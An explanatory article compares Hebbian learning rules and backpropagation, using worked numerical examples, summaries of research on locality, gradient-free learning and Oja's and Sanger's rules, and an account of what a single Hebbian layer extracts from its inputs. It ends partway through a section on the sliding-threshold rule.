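# Hebbian Learning and Backpropagation: What Each Can and Cannot Learn

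## Background: two ways to change a connection

Hebbian learning and backpropagation are two ways of setting the strengths of connections in a neural network, biological or artificial. A Hebbian rule changes a connection based on the correlation between the activities of the two neurons it joins. Backpropagation changes each connection based on its effect on the error in the network's output. Developers train the leading AI systems with backpropagation, while the best-documented plasticity (lasting change in connections) in brains looks Hebbian. Researchers who want to use machines to explain brains, or to build machines that learn as brains may, therefore need to know how much a network can learn with each rule.

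### Neurons, weights and layers

An artificial neuron multiplies each input number by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activity, a rough stand-in for the firing rate of a nerve cell. With inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.4 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3. A connection is excitatory if its weight is positive and inhibitory if its weight is negative.

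The neurons in a network form layers. In a network that reads handwritten digits from images 28 pixels on a side, the input layer holds 784 brightness values and the output layer has ten neurons, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit whose neuron is most active. One or more hidden layers sit between the input and output layers. Each training image comes with its correct digit, but not with correct values for the hidden neurons. With a single hidden layer of 5,000 neurons and every possible connection between adjacent layers, the network has almost four million weights. During training, the network receives examples, and a rule changes the weights a little each time. Testing uses new examples and does not change the weights.

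### Hebb's postulate and the plain rule

The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb set out the first kind of rule in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He postulated that if the axon, or output fibre, of cell A is near enough to cell B to excite it, and A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" B, some growth process or metabolic change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* (Brown, Bligh and Garden, 2021) reprints the passage and traces its many forerunners. Hebb did not claim the idea was new. In a 1977 letter, quoted in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020), he called the postulate "a more operational statement of a widely held idea".

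Most people know Hebb's rule from the neuroscientist Carla Shatz's slogan, "cells that fire together, wire together", which omits the condition that cell A must take part in firing cell B. Two cells can fire together because a third drives them both, and Hebb's wording gives no reason to strengthen the connection between them in that case. The order of firing helps to distinguish the two cases, as Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström (2012) explain in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*. Roughly simultaneous firing suggests a common cause, whereas a cell that regularly fires just before another may be helping to make it fire.

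Hebb's book contains no equation, a point that Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning*, make with some impatience. The simplest formula that later researchers have attached to it is

change in weight = η × input activity × output activity

Here the input activity belongs to the sending neuron and the output activity to the receiving one. The Greek letter η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of each step. With activities of 0.8 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by 0.04.

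This plain rule is looser than the postulate because it has no term for order or cause. The weight grows even when other inputs alone excited the receiving neuron. The rule's effect also depends on how activity is coded. Baldi and Sadowski note that if neurons are either 0 or 1, the product is zero in three of the four possible cases and positive in the fourth, so weights can only go up. With −1 and +1 instead, a weight rises when the two activities agree and falls when they differ. Repetition can also drive the weights up without limit, so practical versions of the rule add a way to restrain their growth.

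### Error, gradient and backpropagation

Nothing in the plain rule depends on whether the network gave the right answer. Backpropagation starts from the answer. It requires a target for each output neuron and an error, a single number for how far the outputs lie from their targets. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the method widely known, used half the squared difference, summed over the output neurons:

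error = ½ × Σ (output − target)²

Squaring treats outputs that are too high and too low alike. The factor of one half is there for convenience, because it makes the slope of this expression with respect to an output equal to the output minus the target.

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, that says how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. A slope of 3 means that raising the weight by 0.001 raises the error by about 0.003. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

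change in weight = −η × slope

Backpropagation computes the slope of the error with respect to every weight in one forward pass and one backward pass. Measuring the slopes by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again would take four million extra runs for a single example in a network with four million weights. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule of calculus, which gives a weight's effect on the error as the product of the effects along the path from the weight to the error. If there are several paths, their products are added.

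1. Compute the activities layer by layer, from input to output, and store them.
2. At each output neuron, take output minus target and multiply it by the slope of the neuron's function at its current sum. This is the neuron's error signal, the amount by which the error would change per unit of change in that sum.
3. For each neuron in the layer below, take the error signal of every neuron it feeds, multiply each by the weight of the connection between them, and add up the products. Multiply the total by the slope of the neuron's own function. Repeat this down to the first hidden layer.
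4. The slope for any weight is the error signal of the receiving neuron times the activity of the sending neuron. Change the weight by −η times that slope.

The third step deals with credit assignment, which means working out how much each hidden connection contributed to a success or an error. Baldi and Sadowski write the Hebbian and backpropagation rules in the same notation, which shows that both multiply the sending neuron's activity by a quantity that belongs to the receiving neuron. That quantity is the receiving neuron's own activity in the plain Hebbian rule and the error signal sent back from the output in backpropagation.

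Rumelhart and colleagues tested the procedure on a problem that no network without a hidden layer can solve. Six inputs, each on or off, form a row, and the output should come on only if the row is symmetrical about its middle. A single input gives no evidence about symmetry, so adding up the evidence from each input separately doesn't work. A network with two hidden neurons learned to solve the problem after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden neuron had acquired weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirror-image inputs, with sizes in the ratio 1:2:4 across the three pairs. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical row therefore cancel to zero. Any other row leaves a remainder, which switches on one of the two hidden neurons, and that neuron suppresses the output. The training data contained only patterns and correct answers, and the network learned to compare mirror-image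 inputs by following the gradient.

Gradient descent can get stuck above the lowest possible error, at a point where any small change to the connection weights would increase the error. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this rarely did much harm, and that they had encountered the problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task.

### Both rules on the same two weights

A chain of two connections, from one input through one hidden neuron to one output, is enough to show the difference. The chain is linear, meaning each neuron passes on its sum unchanged. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the hidden activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. With a target of 0, the error is ½ × 1² = 0.5.

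Hebb's rule multiplies the activities at the two ends of each connection. The change is η × 1 × 0.5 for the first weight and η × 0.5 × 1 for the second, so both weights grow by 0.5η. With η at 0.1, they become 0.55 and 2.05. The output rises to about 1.13, further from the target than before.

The gradient calculation starts with the output's error signal, which in a linear network is the output minus the target, here 1. The slope for the second weight is 1 × 0.5, so that weight changes by −0.5η. The hidden neuron influences the output through the second weight, so its error signal is 1 × 2 = 2. The slope for the first weight is 2 × 1, so that weight changes by −2η. With the same learning rate, the weights become 0.3 and 1.95, the output drops to 0.585, and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

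If the target had been 2, both gradient changes would have had the opposite sign. The Hebbian changes would have been the same, but this time they would have moved the output toward the target. The plain Hebbian rule does not use the target, so its changes can move the output either toward it or away from it.

The 2 in the first gradient change is the value of the second weight, which can't be determined from anything at the first connection. Suppose the second weight were 4 and the target 1. The output would be 2, and the error signal at the output would again be 1. The input, the hidden activity and the first weight would be the same as before, but the correct change to the first weight would be −4η. A formula that uses only those three quantities can't give −2η in one case and −4η in the other.

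A computer program can look up the second weight, but a brain would need a physical way to deliver that information. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) points out that, if the algorithm is taken literally, error signals would have to travel backward through the same synapses that carried activity forward. Rumelhart and colleagues conceded in 1986 that their procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains. The case for Hebbian change in brains is more direct. It begins with the 1973 discovery that synapses strengthen through use, an effect called long-term potentiation. *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* describes long-term potentiation as reflecting a key prediction of Hebb's postulate.

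### Labels, test images and untrained networks

In supervised learning, each example comes with the desired output, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Unsupervised learning has only the examples. A purely Hebbian rule is unsupervised because it uses only the two activities and the weight itself. Backpropagation can be used for both kinds of learning, and *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) calls the opposition between backpropagation and unsupervised learning "a false dichotomy". Backpropagation needs a target, but the input can supply one, as when a network is trained to predict a hidden part of an image from the rest, or to predict what comes next.

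Most of the experiments on images use one of four collections. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, 32 pixels on a side. STL-10 also has ten classes, but its images are 96 pixels on a side. It includes 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, which makes it useful for unsupervised methods. ImageNet, in the version most researchers use, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Random guessing scores 10% on the first three collections and 0.1% on ImageNet.

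An unsupervised network does not output digit labels, so researchers usually score it with a linear readout. They freeze the hidden layers, train a single output layer on them with labels, and measure its accuracy. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare such readouts to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing the system. A readout measures how usable a layer's representation is, meaning the pattern of activity that encodes an input. It does not measure how much information the layer holds, since no layer can contain more information about an image than the image itself. On ResNet-50, a deep network trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio found that the readout's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last stage they probed.

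A good readout score does not prove that the hidden layers learned anything. When the same two researchers attached readouts to an untrained network with random weights on MNIST, the error fell from 8% to 2% going up the layers. Random weights followed by a nonlinear function map the inputs into many new dimensions, where a linear readout can often separate the classes more easily. Experimenters therefore run the same network with untrained hidden layers, called a random-weights control, and credit the learning rule only with improvements over it.

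Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019), in *Biologically plausible deep learning*, carried out this comparison with one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons, each connected to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. These were the test accuracies:

| Hidden layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (readout on raw pixels) | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| Random weights | 98.4% | 52.0% |
| Random Gabor filters (stripe detectors) | 98.9% | 55.6% |
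| Sparse coding with Hebbian-type updates | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 58.3% |

On MNIST, the random layer removes four fifths of the error that the raw pixels leave, and almost no room for improvement remains. A 98% score on MNIST is therefore very little evidence that a Hebbian network has learned useful features. CIFAR-10 separates the methods better, though even there random weights achieve nearly two thirds of the gain from backpropagation, and the Hebbian-type layer does slightly worse than random weights. The Gabor filters do well because someone chose a shape that suits images, not because of learning. All these networks are shallow. For comparison, Illing and colleagues cite roughly 98% on CIFAR-10 for deep networks trained by backpropagation.

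Comparisons with brains also need an untrained network as a control. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks trained with four learning rules, and an untrained network of the same design, with brain scans of people looking at pictures. With images 224 pixels on a side, the untrained network resembled the primary visual cortex (V1) slightly more closely than the network trained by backpropagation did. At 32 pixels, the resolution of the training images, the two did not differ in that area. Trained networks resembled the brain more closely than the untrained one in only one region, the lateral occipital complex, which responds to objects. The trained networks did not differ from one another there.

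## What makes a rule Hebbian, local or gradient-free

"Hebbian", "local" and "gradient-free" are three different properties, though discussions of Hebbian learning often treat them as one. A rule is Hebbian if it changes the strength of a connection according to the correlation between the activities at its two ends. It is local if it uses only quantities present at the connection, whatever they are and however it combines them. It is gradient-free if it never computes the gradient of the task's error.

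Baldi and Sadowski blame much of the confusion on the word "Hebbian", which mixes locality with correlation. They also separate locality from supervision. An unsupervised rule is non-local if it depends on neurons far away in the network, and a supervised rule is local if the target is available at the neuron.

### Five rules in one notation

The table lists the best-known rules side by side, as Baldi and Sadowski do. "Input" is the sending neuron's activity, "output" is the receiving neuron's, and "slope" is the slope of the receiving neuron's activation function at its current sum.

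| Rule | Change in weight is proportional to | Needed besides the two activities |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebb | input × output | nothing |
| Oja | input × output − output² × weight | the weight |
| Perceptron | input × (target − output) | the target |
| Delta | input × (target − output) × slope | the target and the slope |
| Backpropagation | input × error signal | the error signal |

Oja's rule adds a term to the plain Hebbian rule that restrains weight growth. The perceptron and delta rules are error-correcting rules for a single layer. The error signal here is positive when the neuron should be more active. At an output neuron it equals (target − output) × slope, so backpropagation in a network without hidden layers is the delta rule.

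Backpropagation has the same two-term form as Hebb's rule, and it is local if the error signal counts as a local variable. Baldi and Sadowski allow that it might then count as Hebbian, though one could object that an error is a different kind of quantity from a firing rate. That objection seems right. An error is not an activity, so backpropagation is not Hebbian under the definition above, even if it is local.

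A hidden neuron's error signal depends on weights elsewhere in the network, as in the chain of two connections, so calling the signal local does not make it easy to supply.

Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, call locality "a slippery concept", because nobody knows exactly which signals a synapse can use. Neurons communicate mostly in brief spikes, so even the plain Hebbian rule needs some cellular mechanism to estimate the firing rates of the two neurons a synapse connects. However, dopamine and similar chemicals spread widely through the brain and can carry information about reward, so a rule that uses a single reward number for the whole network may also count as local.

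Baldi and Sadowski classify Oja's rule as local but not Hebbian, because its second term multiplies three factors (the output twice and the weight once). They would rather drop the word "Hebbian" altogether. Calling Oja's rule Hebbian, as is usual, is still reasonable. With an input of 0.8, an output of 0.5 and a weight of 0.4, the correlation adds 0.4 and the second term subtracts 0.1, so the change still comes mainly from the correlation.

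### The argument that all learning is gradient descent

The plain Hebbian rule does not compute a gradient, but some theorists hold that any learning rule that works must follow one, even if nothing in the network calculates it.

*Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) starts from the premise that learning lowers some number, called the loss. It counts a rule as effective if the loss is lower at the end of a time window than at the start. The loss may rise temporarily within the window, because its average over a sliding window of that length still falls.

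The argument also assumes that each step is small, so the change in the loss is approximately the sum, over all weights, of slope × change in weight. For the loss to fall, this sum must be negative. For example, if two weights have slopes of 2 and 1, and a rule lowers the first weight by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the sum is −0.02 + 0.01 = −0.01. The loss falls even though the second weight moved the wrong way. A negative sum means that the update lies less than 90 degrees from the direction of steepest descent. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, conclude that even rules known as gradient-free must move against the gradient on average to learn.

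Finally, Shoji and colleagues prove that any update that lowers the loss can be written as natural gradient descent, provided the steps are small enough. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a symmetric positive definite matrix, which never turns a direction by 90 degrees or more, and then moves the opposite way. This is the steepest way down when distance is measured differently. In the example, the matrix with rows (2, −3) and (−3, 5) turns the slopes (2, 1) into (1, −1), and multiplying by −0.01 gives the update above.

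The theorem also gives a measure of how far a rule departs from ordinary gradient descent. A matrix can stretch some directions more than others, and the measure is the smallest ratio of largest to smallest stretch among the matrices the theorem allows. This ratio is 1 for an exact gradient step and grows without limit as the angle between the update and steepest descent approaches 90 degrees. It is about 38 for the two-weight update, which lies about 72 degrees from steepest descent.

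The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the slogan "all learning is gradient descent" suggests. The matrix is constructed afterwards from the update and the gradient, and it can differ at every step, so its existence is no evidence that a synapse has access to the gradient. The choice of matrix also affects what a theory predicts. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule from 2007 for adjusting two parameters of a neuron's response. In 2013 other researchers used the same cost function with a different measure of distance, and so a different matrix, and predicted different changes to the parameters.

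The loss is not uniquely determined either. Bredenberg and Savin point out that an update that lowers one objective also lowers infinitely many similar ones, so choosing among them "reflects the predilections of the theorist, not the system". They also question whether every useful function has a natural loss. Their example is the Hebbian rule in Hopfield networks, which store memories as stable patterns of activity. The rule is useful because of the patterns the network settles into, rather than because it directly minimises an objective.

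### Learning that follows no gradient

In the brain, the same activity can strengthen one synapse and weaken another. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, modelled this diversity by taking gradient descent and reversing the sign of the change for some neurons' outgoing connections. Their smallest network is again a chain with one hidden neuron and two weights, w₁ and w₂. With an input of 1 and a target of s, gradient descent makes these changes:

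change in w₁ = η × w₂ × (s − w₁w₂)

change in w₂ = η × w₁ × (s − w₁w₂)

Curl descent puts a minus sign in front of the second expression. Suppose s is 1, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 1.5, so the output is 0.75. The first weight rises by 0.375η and the second falls by 0.125η, which still moves the output toward the target. If the two weights swap values, the output moves away from the target. Only solutions in which w₂ is larger than w₁ stay stable.

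Weights that start too small never reach a solution. When the steps are tiny, the reversed rule keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so two weights that start at 0.1 circle around zero indefinitely. These changes cannot be the gradient of any objective, because a function cannot keep decreasing around a circle and return to its starting value.

Larger networks tolerated reversing the learning rule for some connections. Ninou and colleagues trained linear networks to match the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. Solutions could remain stable with the rule reversed for up to half of the output-layer connections, depending on the network's shape. Reversing it for connections into the hidden layer made the weights change chaotically unless there were more than about three hidden neurons per input. In nonlinear networks with 1,010 weights, reversing the rule for a single output weight made training faster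 than gradient descent over a broad range of settings, probably because a temporary rise in the error can move the weights away from flat regions where gradient descent slows down.

Ninou and colleagues use these results to argue against the view, which they attribute to the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Konrad Kording, that effective learning must follow a gradient. They also reply to Shoji and colleagues, whose condition fails when the weights circle forever. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows a different matrix at each step, so a run in which the error rises and then falls can still satisfy it over a long enough window. Curl descent shows that a learning rule's changes need not be the ordinary gradient of any single objective. It still uses a teaching signal, since both of its changes contain the error, s − w₁w₂.

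### Descending some objective and descending the task's error

Hebbian rules can follow a gradient exactly and still learn nothing about a task. For a single linear neuron, the gradient of ½ × output² with respect to a weight is input × output, which is Hebb's product, so the plain Hebbian rule performs gradient ascent on ½ × output². The anti-Hebbian rule has the opposite sign and performs gradient descent, which Baldi and Sadowski note tends to drive every weight to zero. Oja's rule increases the variance of the output while keeping the weights bounded.

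Two plain Hebbian layers together don't climb even this kind of objective, although each layer climbs one of its own. In the linear chain with an input of 1, the Hebbian changes are η × w₁ for the first weight and η × w₁² × w₂ for the second. The second change depends on w₁, but the first doesn't depend on w₂. If both changes followed the gradient of a single objective, the first would have to vary with w₂ at the same rate as the second varies with w₁.

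None of these objectives contains the target, so a purely Hebbian rule can help with a classification task only to the extent that the structure of the inputs happens to suit the labels. Hebbian learning may have an objective, but it is gradient-free in the important sense that it has no access to the gradient of the task's error.

### Hebbian-looking changes from ordinary training

If the objective is so hard to read off a rule, one might hope at least to recognise a Hebbian rule from the changes it makes. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, give a reason for doubt. They studied weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction γ (gamma) at each step:

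change in weight = learning signal − γ × weight

Late in training, the weights stop changing on average, so the learning signal and weight decay must cancel. This means the average learning signal equals γ × weight, and pushes each weight to grow as fast as decay shrinks it. The plain Hebbian rule also makes weights grow. If we multiply each connection's average Hebbian change by γ × weight and add up the products, we get γ times the average squared sum at the receiving neurons, which is positive. The learning signal and the Hebbian change therefore point in broadly the same direction on average. The derivation doesn't depend on where the learning signal comes from.

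Koplow and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks trained to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. They measured alignment with the Hebbian change on a scale from −1 (opposite direction) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction).

| Source of the learning signal | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.87 |
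| Random network | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error to each hidden layer through fixed random weights. In the last row, the learning signal is the output of an untrained network that receives only the input data. This signal contains no information about the target, so a network cannot learn anything from it, even though the rule looks Hebbian.

Random noise in the weights can have the opposite effect, making the learning signal look anti-Hebbian. In the regression experiments, the boundary between Hebbian and anti-Hebbian appearance lay where weight decay was proportional to the variance of the noise. Those networks were small, and in larger ones the researchers often found layers with anti-Hebbian alignment even under strong decay, which they could not explain. Weight decay therefore does not always make learning look Hebbian, but it does so often enough that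 Hebbian-looking changes at a synapse do not rule out an error-driven process.

The same problem affects attempts to infer a rule from recordings. *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* describes a method for fitting a formula for synaptic change to an animal's neural activity or behaviour. The formula may use presynaptic activity, postsynaptic activity, the current weight and a global reward. If the real rule also used an error signal specific to each neuron, the fit would have to express its effect through those four quantities, and could attribute part of it to a Hebbian term. A more decisive experiment would hold the two activities fixed and vary the error, because the synaptic change should then vary under an error-driven rule but stay the same under a purely Hebbian one.

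### Sorting four mixed cases

Many proposed learning systems combine ingredients from both traditions, and the label "Hebbian" alone says little about them.

| System | Hebbian | Local | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely Hebbian hidden layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient-trained readout on top of them | No | Yes, if the target reaches the output neurons | No |
| Hebbian update with its sign from backpropagation | In size only | Only if the sign counts as local | No |
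| Reward-gated Hebbian update | In part | Yes, if a broadcast reward counts as local | Yes |
| Evolution of weights | No | No | Yes |

A purely Hebbian stack with a gradient-trained readout learns the task only in its last layer.

When backpropagation supplies the sign of each weight change, the system is much closer to gradient descent than its Hebbian-looking formula makes it seem. The product of the activities sets only the size of each step. Every weight that changes moves in the direction that lowers the task's error, so each term in the sum of slope × change is zero or negative. A small enough step therefore cannot raise the error, unless all the slopes involved are zero.

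A reward-gated update multiplies a Hebbian product by a reward that is the same for every synapse. It computes no derivatives, but some versions follow the task's gradient on average by relating random variations in activity to the reward. Bredenberg and Savin warn that the best-known version, REINFORCE, gives very noisy gradient estimates that get worse as networks grow.

Evolution makes random changes to the weights and keeps the best-performing sets. It does not use the neurons' activities, and it selects whole networks rather than single connections. Raman and O'Leary analyse a similar method that makes a random change to all the weights, then keeps or reverses it depending on performance. This method moves down the task's gradient on average, but its average alignment with steepest descent is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of connections. On the same scale from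 −1 to 1, it is about 0.08 for 100 connections and 0.0004 for four million.

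## What one Hebbian layer finds in its inputs

What a neuron learns with a purely Hebbian rule depends only on its inputs and starting weights. A simple example is a linear neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first input is 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the second is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Negative values represent activity below some resting level. The variance of an input, its average squared distance from its mean, is 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

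### Why the plain rule makes weights grow without limit

The plain Hebbian rule changes w₁ by η × x₁ × y, which equals η × (w₁x₁² + w₂x₁x₂). The inputs are independent, so x₁x₂ averages zero, and the average change is 4ηw₁ for w₁ and ηw₂ for w₂. With η at 0.1, the first weight grows by 40% at each average step and the second by 10%. Weights that start at (0.6, 0.8) reach about (17.4, 2.1) after ten such steps.

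The same thing happens with any inputs. If the weights are the coordinates of an arrow, the arrow's squared length is the sum of the squared weights. Lecture slides from MIT prove that a small Hebbian step adds 2ηy², which is never negative, to this squared length. Larger weights also produce larger outputs, and so larger changes. *Oja's Rule and Principal Component Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, reports a simulation in which the arrow grew from a length of 1 to about 35.6 million in 6,000 steps, with η at only 0.001.

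As the arrow grows, it keeps turning toward x₁. After ten steps in the two-input example, w₁ is already eight times as large as w₂. The plain rule therefore gives the arrow a direction that reflects a definite property of the inputs, and only the length needs fixing.

### Oja's rule and the direction of greatest variance

One remedy is to divide all the weights by the arrow's length after every step, which keeps the length at 1. In *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, Oja (1982) suggested that a real neuron might have such a limit because its synapses compete for a scarce resource, such as receptor molecules. The division isn't local, because the length depends on every weight of the neuron, but Oja showed that a local term has almost the same effect when η is small.

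1. Start with weights of length 1 and add the Hebbian change, so that each weight w becomes w + η × input × y.
2. The squared length is now 1 + 2ηy², plus a term in η² that is small enough to ignore.
3. Dividing by the length is then nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − ηy².
4. Multiply out and drop the terms in η² again. What remains is Oja's rule:

change in weight = η × (input × output − output² × weight)

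When the arrow is longer than 1, the subtracted term outweighs the Hebbian term on average, so the arrow shrinks, and when it is shorter than 1, it grows. In the simulation where the arrow reached a length of 35.6 million under the plain rule, it ended at 1.0001 under Oja's rule.

In the two-input example, the average squared output is 4w₁² + w₂², which is 2.08 for weights of (0.6, 0.8). The average changes at η = 0.1 are

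change in w₁ = 0.1 × 0.6 × (4 − 2.08) ≈ 0.115

change in w₂ = 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 2.08) ≈ −0.086

and the new weights are about (0.715, 0.714). Each weight grows or shrinks according to whether its input's variance is above or below the average squared output. For an arrow of length 1, the average squared output always lies between the two variances, 1 and 4. The first weight therefore keeps growing and the second keeps shrinking until the weights reach (1, 0). If w₁ starts out negative, they reach the mirror image, (−1, 0). Weights of exactly (0, 1) would also stay put on average, but the slightest nonzero value of w₁ would grow.

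The argument also works for correlated inputs, because there is always a set of perpendicular directions along which the weighted sums are uncorrelated. The weights line up with the direction that has the greatest variance, and statisticians call the weighted sum along it the first principal component. Oja's theorem requires that one direction have more variance than the others and that the starting weights not be exactly perpendicular to it. The learning rate must also fall gradually toward zero for the weights to settle completely. The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. *ODE-Inspired Analysis for the Biological Version of Oja's Rule* (Chou and Wang, 2019) gave the first guarantee on the speed of convergence.

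Correlation between inputs affects what the neuron learns as much as the size of each input does. Suppose x₂ reached the neuron through five connections instead of one. A weight vector of length 1, spread equally over the five copies, would give an output with a variance of 5. The most x₁ could give is 4, so the neuron would learn x₂ instead.

### A label the Hebbian neuron loses

Now suppose each input pair is labeled with the sign of x₂. After learning, the Hebbian neuron's weights are (1, 0), so its output is x₁. Because x₁ is independent of the label, no readout of this neuron can predict the label better than guessing.

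Learning has actually made the neuron worse for this task. With the starting weights of (0.6, 0.8), the four input pairs produced four different outputs:

| Inputs | Label | Output before learning | Output after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | + | 2.0 | 2 |
| (2, −1) | − | 0.4 | 2 |
| (−2, 1) | + | −0.4 | −2 |
| (−2, −1) | − | −2.0 | −2 |

Before learning, a readout that labeled outputs above 1 as "+" would have been right in three of the four cases. After learning, every threshold gives 50% accuracy.

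An error-correcting neuron with the same inputs and starting weights learns to output the label. Its target is the label, which is 1 or −1 and here equals x₂. It changes each weight by η × input × (target − output). On average, the first weight changes by −4ηw₁ and the second by η × (1 − w₂). With η = 0.1, one average step moves the weights to (0.36, 0.82), and learning ends at (0, 1), where the output always equals the target.

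The Hebbian neuron would have predicted the label perfectly if the label had been the sign of x₁. It would also have learned x₂ if someone had recorded it in units a third as large, since its values would then be ±3 and its variance 9. The choice of units and the number of copies of an input are both unrelated to the label. Oja's rule keeps whatever is large, frequent or strongly correlated in the inputs, which may not be what matters for the task.

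### More than one component

A layer of neurons that all follow Oja's rule on the same inputs would learn the same component over and over. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, solved this by putting the neurons in order and removing from the input what the earlier ones already capture. The first neuron follows Oja's rule. The second follows it too, but on a reduced input:

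reduced input = input − (output of neuron 1 × weights of neuron 1)

The third neuron's input also lacks the second neuron's contribution, and so on. In the example, the first neuron learns x₁, which leaves (0, x₂) for the second. The second neuron's weights end at (0, 1) or (0, −1), and its output encodes the label.

Sanger proved that the neurons converge to the principal components in order of variance, and no other linear layer of the same width allows a more accurate linear reconstruction of the inputs. In one test, eight neurons learned from 8-by-8-pixel blocks of one photograph. Their rounded outputs described each block in 23 bits instead of 512, with a reconstruction error of 4.3% of the image's variance. The same weights also worked on a photograph not used in training. If a layer has fewer neurons than the inputs have components, it discards the components with the least variance,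 along with any information about labels they carry.

Backpropagation reaches nearly the same solution when it trains a network to reproduce its input through a narrow linear hidden layer. Sanger cites a proof by Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik that the error is lowest when the hidden neurons together span the leading principal components. Each hidden neuron usually represents a mixture of components instead of a single one. So in linear networks trained without labels, the layer as a whole keeps nearly the same information under either rule.

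A linear layer can compress its inputs, but it can't make the classes easier for a linear readout to separate. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum of the original inputs, which the readout could have computed directly. A layer needs nonlinear neurons to improve on the raw inputs.

### Competition and anti-Hebbian connections

Competition also makes neurons differ, but it doesn't put them in order. In its simplest form, only the neuron with the strongest response to an input changes its weights, moving them toward that input. Sanger expected each neuron to converge to the principal component of the inputs for which it wins. Competition therefore detects clusters, or groups of similar inputs. Inhibitory neurons could implement this competition in a brain. In the visual system model in *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, active excitatory neurons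 drive inhibitory ones, which suppress nearby excitatory neurons.

Two competing neurons group the four input pairs most tightly when they split them by the sign of x₁, so the label can again be lost from their output. With four neurons, each pair can have its own neuron, and a linear readout can then learn any labelling of the pairs. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because 20 inputs with two values each already have more than a million patterns.

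Anti-Hebbian connections between neurons in the same layer detect correlation among the outputs. When two neurons are active together, the inhibitory connection between them grows stronger, until their outputs are no longer correlated. This keeps the neurons from learning the same feature, but some other rule has to determine which features they learn. Both kinds of learning can happen at the same time. *Synapse-type-specific competitive Hebbian learning forms functional recurrent networks* describes simulated circuits in which every excitatory and inhibitory connection learned by a competitive Hebbian rule. The neurons became selective for particular stimuli, and their activity became decorrelated.

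### Sparse and independent features

Oja's rule does not single out any direction if the inputs have the same variance in every direction. Researchers often create this situation on purpose by whitening the inputs, which means decorrelating them and rescaling them to equal variance. After whitening, the distribution of values can still differ in shape from one direction to another.

Suppose x₁ is now 1 or −1, while x₂ is 0 eight times out of nine and otherwise 3 or −3. Both have a variance of 1, but x₂ is sparse: it is usually silent and occasionally large. The average fourth power shows the difference, since it is 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂. A Hebbian rule can detect this difference if it uses the cube of the output:

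change in weight = η × input × output³

If the weight vector stays at length 1, this rule increases the average fourth power of the output. In the example, that average is (1 + 2w₂²)², which is lowest when w₂ is 0 and highest when w₂ is 1 or −1. The neuron therefore learns the sparse input, x₂, even though x₁ varies just as much.

*Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (Brito and Gerstner, 2016) generalised this. A rule that multiplies the input by a function f of the neuron's weighted sum increases the average of F, the function whose slope is f. If f is the weighted sum itself, the rule maximises variance. Many other choices of f favour features with long tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a bell curve of the same variance. Reversing the sign of such an f makes the rule favour the features with the shortest tails instead.

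Long tails also help to separate independent causes. A mixture of several independent sparse signals is less sparse than each signal alone, so a neuron that learns the sparsest weighted sum of its inputs tends to pick out one source. Nonlinear Hebbian rules can use this method, called independent component analysis, to separate the voices in recordings of several people talking at once. It requires independent sources with suitable distributions, and again no label determines which source a neuron finds.

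### The sliding threshold

Whitening is a large favour to the learning rule, and a brain's inputs are unlikely to arrive perfectly whitened. A rule that Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (1982), in *Theory for the Development of Neuron Selectivity*, proposed for the visual cortex turns out to need less of this help. In a common form, it is

change in weight = η × input × output × (output − threshold)

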